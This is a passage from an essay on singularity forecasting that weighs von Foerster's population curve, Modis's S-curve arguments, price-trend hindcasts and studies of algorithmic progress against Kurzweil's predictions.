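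Under the formula, the growth rate should have kept rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then began to fall, so the mechanism had stopped working decades before this was visible in the totals.

The trend could not have continued in any case. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so population growth of 14% a year would have required more than half of them to give birth every year, even if nobody died.

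But the population stopped following the curve long before it reached that limit. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that the population had grown because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because people were having more babies. As more children survived, families chose to have fewer, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, adds that rising living standards gave people other things they preferred to do. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to International Business Times UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

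Von Foerster's theory was that more people would produce more technology, which would support more people. The first part held up reasonably well, but the second failed because people who could afford more children stopped wanting them. There was no sign of this in two thousand years of data, because for nearly all of that time better conditions had meant a larger population.

The 2026 date was also less certain than it looked. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday in about 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. The programme for the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* in Vienna included "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time".

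The failure also makes the coincidence that impressed Korotayev weaker evidence. Population had stopped following its hyperbolic curve more than twenty years before he wrote, so the date when that curve reaches infinity couldn't support the similar date he found in the milestones.

A month before the date von Foerster had predicted for doomsday, Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that the world population was still finite, but that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI. Von Foerster's curve stopped holding because people wanted fewer children. Copying a program doesn't depend on that, but a feedback loop can fail at any of its links.

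## Exponential growth and limits: whether every trend flattens

Von Foerster's population curve failed because one link in its feedback loop stopped holding. In his 2012 critique of Kurzweil, Theodore Modis argued that every exponential trend eventually flattens, because natural growth always follows an S-curve and an apparent exponential is just the early part of one. Kurzweil accepts that his exponentials will end, but says this will happen after the singularity, when it no longer matters. So they disagree about how far away the limit is, and it isn't obvious that anyone can tell from the curve.

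### Modis's ceiling

Modis's standard example is rabbits in a fenced field. They multiply faster when there are more of them, and more slowly when less grass remains. If growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room still left, the result is the logistic curve

x = K / (1 + A · e^(−kt))

where K is the ceiling. While x is small, the curve almost coincides with the exponential

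E = (K/A) · e^(kt)

To find how far apart they are later, let u stand for e^(kt)/A, so that E = Ku and x = Ku/(1 + u). The share of the ceiling reached so far is p = x/K = u/(1 + u), which rearranges to u = p/(1 − p). As a fraction of the current level, the gap is therefore

(E − x)/x = u = p/(1 − p)

When growth has reached 13% of the ceiling, the gap is 0.13/0.87, or 15%. At the halfway point the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. (Modis describes the gap as a fraction of the ceiling, but the numbers in his table are fractions of the current level. Measured against the ceiling, the gap at 13% would be only 2%.)

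Modis thinks most people would notice the difference once an exponential curve is 15% higher than the logistic curve it initially matches. If so, a logistic trend that still looks exponential has reached at most 13% of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level.

He needs a separate argument to show that the ceiling isn't a million times higher. He accepts that an exponential has no real "knee", but uses the word for the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He argues that this can't happen below about a tenth of the ceiling, and compares it to a seedling, which is still vulnerable to rabbits when it is less than a tenth of its final height.

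In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concluded that any trend now approaching its knee has room to grow by a factor of seven to ten, which he did not find alarming. His historical cases give a slightly higher limit. By the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all the horses in American personal transport, cumulative US oil production was 7% of the ceiling he fits to it, so the ceiling was about 14 times that total.

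The seedling comparison is circular. Botanists can say what fraction of its final height a seedling has reached because they know how tall an oak grows. Nobody has comparable knowledge about computing, and a technology can matter a great deal at a tiny fraction of its eventual level. Intel's 486 chip of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, about 0.04% of the 3.1 billion on Poulson, the Intel processor that Modis mentioned in 2012. Yet personal computers had already changed office work by 1989. Computing per dollar has since exceeded Modis's limit too, as Nvidia's AI chips improved about 37-fold on that measure between 2016 and 2025.

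### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

Suppose a technology scores 1 in year 0, 2 in year 10 and 4 in year 20, and each measurement could be wrong by 3%. The table shows an exponential and three S-curves that all pass exactly through the first and last measurements.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 400 | Ceiling of 40 | Ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
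| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 10.9 |
| 60 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 27.0 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 1,024 | 291 | 39.0 | 19.8 |

During the first twenty years the four curves are never more than 3% apart, so the data fit all of them. By year 100 the highest is about fifty times the lowest.

The example also shows a problem with Modis's 13%. By year 20, the last S-curve has reached a fifth of its ceiling, and by his formula its exponential should be 25% higher. But his formula compares the S-curve with the exponential it followed in the distant past. A forecaster doesn't know that exponential and has to fit one to the data, which removes most of the gap. In Modis's own oil example, the fitted exponential and the S-curve separate only at about 20% of the ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential could therefore be closer to its ceiling than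 he allows, or much further away.

More measurements would average out some of the error, but the forecaster could use them to find the ceiling only by also knowing that the curve was exactly logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes curves that grow at a constant percentage rate until they reach half their ceiling, then begin to slow. Even unlimited perfect measurements taken below the halfway point would not help a forecaster predict how high such a curve will go.

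They also tested the easier case, in which the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. They took five points from before the midpoint of a curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the calculation began by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and the average of that range is 1.

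Forecasters have often misjudged when growth would flatten. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that US oil production would peak in about 1970, but he also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and it kept rising. A paper of July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14.12 million people in total. A year later, Sandberg and colleagues noted that there had already been at least ten times as many cases. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, even from error-free simulated data. The same problem affects sales forecasts for new products, according to *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026).

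When S-curves fitted to early data are wrong, they usually flatten too early and too low. They tend to put the turning point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), Modis warns that fitting programs produce the earliest and lowest plateau the data allow, and he advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling.

His critique of Kurzweil shows how much the choice of data matters. He fits an S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009, and it levels off this century at no more than about ten billion people. When he uses data from the past two thousand years instead, the curve levels off in about 2700 at 1.75 trillion.

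This doesn't help Kurzweil's case either, because early data can't show that a ceiling is far away. A forecaster has to know what drives the growth and what could stop it.

### Dinosaurs and the end of work

One of Lanier's two examples of trends that stopped was the size of dinosaurs. Many grew larger and larger in a kind of arms race, and Lanier imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" predicting that its descendants would soon stand on tiptoe and touch the moon. Instead, the dinosaurs died out. He thought they couldn't have kept growing anyway, and that evolution moved on to other arms races. Kurzweil replied that better price-performance, unlike greater size, is always an advantage.

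A trend can stop because nobody benefits from more of something or because nobody can supply it. Kurzweil's reply addresses only the first possibility. Modis disputes even that part, because people no longer demand faster cars or thinner pocket calculators, and he expects them to tire of faster computers too. So far they haven't, since spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025. But growth can reach a physical limit even when more would be useful. If an animal doubles in every dimension, it weighs eight times as much, while its leg bones are only four times as strong, so it might be unable to stand even if a larger body would otherwise be a great advantage.

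Lanier was wrong to say that the race to bigness never came back. Blue whales can weigh well over 100 tonnes, more than any known dinosaur, and whales reached such sizes only in the past few million years. Water supports their weight, so the limit on the size of land animals doesn't apply to them. This resembles Kurzweil's claim that a new technique takes over when an old one reaches its limit, although the replacement took some sixty million years.

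Lanier's other example is a forecast that Time magazine published in 1966. As he tells it, Time expected automation to advance so far by 2000 that no American would work for a living. The state would give everyone a comfortable income, which Time put at $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 money, or at least $160,000 in 2000 money. But in April 2000, 64.7% of Americans aged 16 and over had jobs, the highest share on record.

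Kurzweil answered that one wrong prediction doesn't discredit every discussion of trends. That is true, but Time's prediction failed even though the trend didn't flatten. Lanier acknowledges that productivity kept rising exponentially, and he suggests several reasons why people went on working, including growing inequality, the work ethic and the public's rejection of nuclear power. Time projected the technology fairly well but misjudged what society would do with it. Kurzweil takes a similar risk whenever he bases a prediction about human life on the price of computing.

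### Is the chain an S-curve too?

Kurzweil's main reply to the S-curve objection is that progress with each technique flattens, but a new technique takes over, as happened with his five paradigms of computing. *The real cost of sequencing* likewise describes the decades of exponential improvement in chips and disk drives as many overlapping S-curves.

Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but says that slow periods separate them and that the whole chain is itself a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. Both chains ended, but chemistry limits the number of stable elements, and geography limits how much track a country needs. Those limits are little help in estimating where the ceiling for computing might be.

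Modis used American oil production as an example of an S-curve, but it later became a chain of S-curves. Annual production peaked in 1970 and mostly declined for almost forty years, as his S-curve implies. Then fracking let drillers extract oil that they previously couldn't extract at a profit. Production passed its old record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. This history partly supports both Modis and Kurzweil, because a new technique started a new S-curve, as Kurzweil would expect, but only after decades of mostly falling production.

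Modis also proposes a way to locate the ceiling of the whole chain. In his model, the life cycles of successive products lengthen until the middle of the large S-curve and then shorten. If a worker loading boxes for a computer manufacturer noticed that the names on them were changing three times as often as they used to, the worker could conclude from this theory that the technology was about 87% exhausted.

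Modis applied the method to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and its two successors only a little more than half as long, so he estimated that Windows would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012. He expected the process to end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10, which appeared in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had, so by Modis's rule XP could no longer mark the middle of the curve. A product's lifespan depends partly on a company's marketing plans, so it is a poor measure of how much room a technology has left to grow.

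There is better evidence that progress is uneven. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. They tracked the best available products for 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted an advance whenever the leading level rose by at least 26% from one observation to the next. About 78% of episodes of advance lasted one year. On average, 79% of the total gain over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. They cite an earlier study by Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis that found that the performance of 14 technologies rose in irregular steps instead of one S-curve.

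This supports Modis's claim about slow periods, but growth that comes in steps can continue for a long time. In computing, the pauses have been short. Computing power per dollar still doubled about every three years from 1975 to 1985, the slowest decade since the Second World War.

Physics gives some idea of how much room for improvement is left. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation on 16-bit numbers, more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. Each operation erases many bits, perhaps a thousand, but that would still leave room for a 200,000-fold improvement. Energy is only part of what chips cost, and nobody knows whether engineers can get anywhere near the minimum. But if the chain does have a ceiling 14 times higher than today's level, something other than the minimum energy for erasing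 a bit sets it.

### How well trends have predicted prices

Researchers have collected price histories for dozens of technologies to test how often trends continue, which arguments about dinosaurs and railways can't show. Their method, called hindcasting, is to pick a past year, forecast later prices using only the data available by then, and compare the forecasts with the actual prices.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) covers 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Nagy and colleagues found that computing progresses unusually fast, but that many other products also get cheaper roughly exponentially.

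One study compared several rules for extending a trend. Under the general version of Moore's law, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production of nearly every technology was also growing exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction.

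The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more for the distant future. If Moore's law is right, costs will keep falling as time passes, but if Wright's law is right, they will fall more slowly once production stops growing exponentially, as it eventually must. Past data isn't enough to tell which law would hold then.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast forecasting errors grow. They treated the logarithm of a price as a random walk with a trend. Each year it moves by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, is proportional to

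τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the trend with only m years of data, because the effect of any error in that estimate grows with every year of the forecast.

They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five most recent yearly changes. The errors grew as the formula predicts, but were larger than its simplest version implies, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. The table applies their corrected formula to two of the technologies, using all the data they had for each. The ranges should contain the actual price 95% of the time.

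| Years ahead | Transistors: expected price fall | Range of error | Solar panels: expected price fall | Range of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12-fold | 4.4 times too high or low | 1.6-fold | 2.5 times too high or low |
| 10 | 150-fold | 9.5 times | 2.7-fold | 4.2 times |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 35 times | 7.4-fold | 9.6 times |

Transistor prices fell so fast that a 35-fold error in a price forecast corresponds to an error of only about seven years in timing. Someone who asked when transistors would reach a certain price, instead of what they would cost in a certain year, could have got a useful answer two decades ahead. For solar panels, which improve more slowly, the same calculation gives an uncertainty of about 23 years.

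Solar panel prices have since fallen faster than Farmer and Lafond's central forecast, which was that the 2013 price of 82 cents per watt would fall to about 15 cents by 2030, before inflation. In 2024 panels were already selling on the world market for about 10 cents, or roughly 7 cents in 2013 money. That was far below the central forecast for 2024, but just inside the 95% range.

Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so the method would probably have done worse in real use. At the longest horizons, progress was slightly slower than predicted. This could mean the trends were starting to flatten, but few of the price histories are long enough to show it. Up to 11 years ahead, the bias was too small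 to distinguish from chance.

Other tests have given mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a study in which Moore's law, fitted to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, correctly predicted the range for the next four years. In another study, both experts and trend-based models underestimated how quickly the costs of six energy technologies would fall. M'Hamdi and Jeong found that adding information about competition and the mix of products on sale did not improve on simple trends for 204 component capabilities.

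Researchers have used simple trends to forecast prices up to about twenty years ahead, with errors they can estimate. Modis's warning that an exponential must soon bend would have misled people in many of these cases. But Kurzweil's 2005 forecasts for 2029 and 2045 were 24 and 40 years ahead, further than Farmer and Lafond tested. He was also forecasting the effects of cheap computing, and forecasts of that kind have no comparable record of tests.

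### Modis's forecasts

Modis made several predictions in 2012 that are now old enough to check.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Internet use in the US has reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population | More than 90% |
| Internet use in the EU will not rise much above 67% | About 90% |
| Internet use elsewhere will rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years | Roughly 60% by 2022 |
| US economic growth will slow progressively from 2013 | About 2.4% a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with 1.8% from 2000 to 2012 |
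| Transistors per chip will increase less than eightfold | About 15-fold on Nvidia's largest single chips between 2012 and 2024 |

Modis's Internet forecasts failed badly. He expected large growth in Africa, China and India, but only after a decade of slow growth while they built the infrastructure. Instead, cheap smartphones brought billions of people online over mobile networks. His S-curve was fitted to people who used the Internet mainly on computers, and it couldn't show how many others would join once they no longer needed a computer.

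He was closer on the economy. US growth averaged about 3.6% a year in the second half of the 20th century, so it has slowed, and he was right that Kurzweil's exponential fitted the data poorly. But the slowdown didn't continue after 2013 as his S-curve required. (The financial crisis of 2008 makes the earlier period look unusually bad, which exaggerates the recovery.)

Modis was wrong about the ceiling on transistors, but growth did slow, as he predicted. Doubling every two years would have produced a 64-fold increase over those twelve years, whereas the actual 15-fold increase amounts to doubling about every three. Counting whole processors supports Kurzweil more. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion transistors, about thirty times as many as Poulson, though much of that chip is for graphics.

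Modis has also made some successful forecasts with S-curves. He fitted one to US AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many people feared that the disease would spread without limit. The curve predicted that AIDS would level off in the 1990s at 2.3% of all deaths, and it did. By 1988 deaths were probably approaching the midpoint of his curve, which is about where such fits start to be reliable. His energy forecast from the same year was less accurate. He had expected natural gas to replace oil while coal declined, but coal kept its share, largely at the expense of gas.

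### Kurzweil's forecasts

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts can be checked against his own estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Computers disappear into glasses and contact lenses by 2009 | Most people still use phones and laptops in 2026 |
| Supercomputers match the brain's capacity in about 2010 | IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012 |
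| Life expectancy rises by more than a year every year from about 2011 | US life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2011 and 79.0 in 2024 |
| $1,000 buys the brain's capacity in about 2023 | About a hundredth of that capacity |

The supercomputer forecast was good, but Kurzweil's forecast of the computing power $1,000 would buy in 2023 was far too high. Nvidia's best gaming graphics card at the time cost about $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2001 money, and performed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year in computing per dollar, it would take about twelve years to make up the difference. Supercomputers did better partly because governments spent more on them, whereas the other forecast assumed a fixed budget of $1,000.

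Kurzweil also made well over a hundred predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In 2010 he reviewed 147 of those for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, one of Sandberg's co-authors, asked volunteers to assess the predictions independently. They rated about 42% of the 2009 predictions and about a quarter of the 2019 predictions as true or mostly true. They judged more than half of the 2019 predictions outright false.

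Vague wording explains some of the difference between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers', but he plainly graded himself too generously. Even so, 42% is a respectable score for such specific predictions made ten years ahead. Many of his mistakes were about timing. For example, he expected people to be starting to use automated personalities as companions and teachers by 2019, which describes 2025 much better.

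Kurzweil's deadline for human-level AI, the end of 2029, is still three years away. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would by then pass a demanding version of the Turing test, with two-hour interviews. Machines have already passed an easier version. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges who talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes took the AI for the human 73% of the time. The stronger claim, that AI will do everything any person can do, including nursing and plumbing as well as mathematics, has not come true yet. But after Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Kurzweil's date looks far less extravagant than it did in 2005.

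Kurzweil's AI date has held up better than the price forecast he used to support it. He expected machines to become intelligent once an ordinary buyer could afford as much computing power as a brain has. Instead, companies spent billions of dollars on chips and shared the resulting models among many millions of users. This made up for prices falling more slowly than he forecast, but it did not follow from his price curve.

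## Quantity and quality: whether faster computers bring better software, ideas and growth

Kurzweil's price curves show how much calculation a dollar buys, but not what people get out of it. He also has to assume that faster chips lead to intelligent software, and that intelligent software speeds up science and the economy. Lanier attacked the first assumption in discussing the fifth belief on his list, that Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. Economists have mostly questioned the second assumption.

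### Brittle software and an overnight job

Lanier called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers don't write much better software as computers get faster. He saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the new hardware's capacity. He admitted that this was a little unfair, since speech recognition and translation had improved.

He mainly blamed brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends." One wrong character can stop a program, whereas a slightly damaged plant usually just grows a little worse. Brittle programs are risky to change, so people keep the old ones and build on top of them, which is how lock-in arises. Programmers rushing to release software for the next generation of chips also take shortcuts that make later changes harder.

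His example is a program on his laptop that indexed all his files so that he could search them by content. In about 1990 this took an hour. Ten years later, on a far better laptop, the program had to run overnight. One reason he gives is that the work often grows faster than the data. Suppose processors became 100 times as fast over the decade, as they would by doubling in speed every 18 months, and the files grew from ten million words to a billion.

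| How the work grows with the number of words, n | Increase in work | Time on the new laptop |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 100-fold | 1 hour |
| n · log n | 129-fold | 1.3 hours |
| n^1.5 | 1,000-fold | 10 hours |
| n² | 10,000-fold | 100 hours |

Lanier's other explanation, that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off the disks, fits the overnight run better than the third row does. If the connection was only 10 times as fast and had to carry 100 times as much data, the job would take ten hours however fast the processor was. The third row would also explain the overnight run, but a program that builds an index mostly sorts words, and good sorting methods follow the second row, which accounts for less than twenty extra minutes.

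Algorithms whose work grows steeply with the amount of data also weaken Kurzweil's case less than Lanier suggests. If the work grows with the square of the data, a computer 100 times as fast can handle 10 times as much data in the same time. When computer speed doubles every 18 months, the amount of data it can handle still grows exponentially, but doubles every three years. This growth stops being exponential only if the work grows exponentially with the data. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer 100 times as fast can handle only six more items.

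Lanier's most ambitious argument was that the parts of a system that change quickly can't change very much. Germs evolve resistance to a new drug within a few years, but would need an immensely long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could write a Java applet, a small web program, in an afternoon, but it would look much like every other applet. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on Linux would one day grow big enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier thought they were expecting a fast-changing part of the system to make a large change that only slow-changing parts can make.

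### Kurzweil's reply and the 23 million bytes

Kurzweil answered that complex software needn't be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care. He said computers seemed slow because users kept demanding more of them, and that anyone who missed the old software could go back to it. Speech recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, but by 2001 a program with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 and made far fewer mistakes.

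Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubles about every six years. He based this on his own companies, where three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If that means 12 person-months instead of 144, productivity doubled about every seven years, which is close to his estimate, but the evidence is his recollection of his own teams. He put the doubling time for processors at one year. At these rates, software would improve 32-fold over thirty years and hardware a billionfold, so Kurzweil's own estimates support Lanier's complaint that software was falling behind.

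Kurzweil expected the gap to be closed by self-organising methods such as neural networks, rather than by programmers writing intelligence line by line. These methods adjust themselves to examples and can behave in ways their designers didn't foresee. He proposed to learn how to arrange them by reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how each region processes information and copying the method. Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing, and Kurzweil thought thirty years would be enough for the several hundred others.

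He argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. Its three billion letters take up about 800 million bytes, and he estimated that removing the repetitions leaves 23 million, less than Microsoft Word. The brain has some 100 trillion connections, and a description of them all would be about a million times longer than the genome. The genome must therefore specify processes that start out partly at random and then organise themselves through experience.

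That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that engineers need only 23 million bytes of knowledge. As the biologist P. Z. Myers objected in 2010, a genome produces a brain only inside a cell, which uses an enormous amount of chemistry to read it. Lanier's meteor data had the same problem, since they were a program only for the right computer.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the singularity isn't near. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists their premises. In their view, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without fully understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

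Their main reason was the complexity brake, their term for the way scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they learn more about a natural system. The economist Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their claim that evolution has individually refined every structure in the brain, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors. Understanding the brain therefore gets harder with each discovery. They argued that duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because even a perfect scan doesn't show how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy wouldn't be enough to simulate its flight. Kling thought research on cancer and economics also gets harder in this way.

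In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had parodied the title of his book but seemed not to have read it. He repeated the argument that the genome contains far too little information to specify a separate design for every circuit in the brain. The cerebellum, for example, repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and had acquired much of its knowledge by processing ordinary documents.

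Neither side could derive a date from its argument. AI Impacts noted that without some measure of progress in brain science and AI, nobody could say whether slow progress would be too slow to produce a singularity by 2045. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, questioned the premise that the singularity requires a deep theory of cognition, since people can model and simulate systems they don't understand.

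### What happened

Allen and Greaves were right about neuroscience. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Kurzweil had expected working models of its several hundred regions by about now, but nobody has them.

But AI came from the approach that Allen and Greaves discussed most briefly. Engineers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, images and code without first discovering how people think. Allen and Greaves's bird example weakens their own argument, because engineers built aeroplanes without being able to simulate a bird. Cannon was right that understanding wasn't necessary, although he expected scanning to replace it.

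Kurzweil was partly right. He said that copying the brain was not the only route to machine intelligence, and he expected self-organising methods to prevail, which they did. He was also right that a design for something complicated can be short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code, not counting the software libraries it uses. The model's knowledge comes from the training data and is stored in 124 million learned numbers.

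This is also a good counterexample to Lanier's claim about layers. The learned numbers are the fast layer. A few months of training can produce a new set, which may let the model translate Finnish or prove theorems when the old set didn't. The slow layer still matters, because most leading language models use some version of the transformer, a network design from 2017. But that layer left far more room for change than Lanier's trade-off suggests.

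Lanier described the brittleness of software more accurately than he predicted its consequences. He complained that software demands perfection "in a universe that prefers statistics", and the software that eventually dealt well with speech and language was statistical. A chatbot can usually handle a misspelled question, but ordinary software remains as brittle as he said. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing hospital clinics. Lanier also predicted that if hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, nearly everyone alive would be busy looking after computers, on "a planet of helpdesks", but most people still do other work.

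AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so programmers' productivity may now be doubling faster than once every six years. But the news site Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute.

### Computing, data and methods

Researchers measure progress in AI software by the computing it saves. If a new training method gets a network to the same test score with a third of the computing, it counts as a threefold gain.

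Measured this way, software was never quite as stagnant as Lanier thought. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that over several decades, better methods had contributed 50% to 100% as much improvement as better hardware. Grace warned that these were probably favourable examples, since people keep good records where progress is fast. Hernandez and Brown found that the computing needed to match a leading 2012 network at recognising objects in photographs had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

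The estimates for language models are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a gain of four- or fivefold a year for two families of models, with error ranges that together run from no gain to tenfold. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, guesses tenfold a year once training after the initial stage is included, but would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold. He finds one implication of his guess hard to believe, a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, models released almost six years apart whose designs aren't all that different.

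One explanation is that a few methods help only at large scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small networks with and without the main innovations of the period, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. The innovations' effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but the innovations together made training only 7.9 times as efficient.

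They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. Extended to the budgets of 2023, their results break down like this:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (a better balance between network size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Measured logarithmically, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total progress. Someone with a small computer would have seen hardly any of this progress. The weak point is the extrapolation, which Ho notes goes about five powers of ten beyond the experiments.

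The other explanation is better training data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, says its effect is far larger than that of most changes to the networks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training different combinations of public network designs and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0 and six years of better designs a factor of 3.7. Again the gains overlapped, since the newest design with the newest data was worth about 15, not the 44 or so that multiplying the two would give. Their networks were tiny by current standards, and they think careful selection of data matters less for large ones. They also think new designs helped mainly by letting engineers use huge amounts of computing without the training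 breaking down, which an experiment on small networks can't measure.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, training compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. Training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 in 2023 to GPT-4.5 in 2025, while industry-wide improvements in data and methods together contributed a factor of 7.5.

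The comparison exaggerates the growth in computing, because Llama 2 was not the most heavily trained model of its time. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, released a few months earlier, used about 25 times as much computing. Dividing 5,000 by 25 still leaves a 200-fold increase, far more than 7.5. Methods and data matter most at lower levels of performance. Among the major developers, the computing needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

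So more computing did produce better answers, but large improvements took enormous increases. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A model that gets half the questions right would get 69% with ten times the computing, 83% with a hundred times and 91% with a thousand times. The computing power that a dollar bought only roughly doubled between those two models, so nearly all of the increase in computing came from spending more.

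### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Kurzweil's feedback loop requires better tools to make the next improvement easier. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested something very close to this. They started from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

where research productivity means the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To count researchers, they divided spending on research by the wage of skilled workers.

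Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates that by the end the industry needed 18 times as many researchers to achieve this, so research productivity had fallen by about 7% a year. Across the US economy, the number of researchers had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Growth therefore fell to roughly half its earlier rate (23/41). The paper found similar declines in the productivity of medical research and of research to raise crop yields.

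The chip figures are a problem for Kurzweil because chip designers had as good access to improving computers as any engineers. Their tools became enormously more powerful, yet each doubling still took more people than the last. The trend stayed exponential because companies kept adding researchers, and they can't do that forever unless something other than people can do the research.

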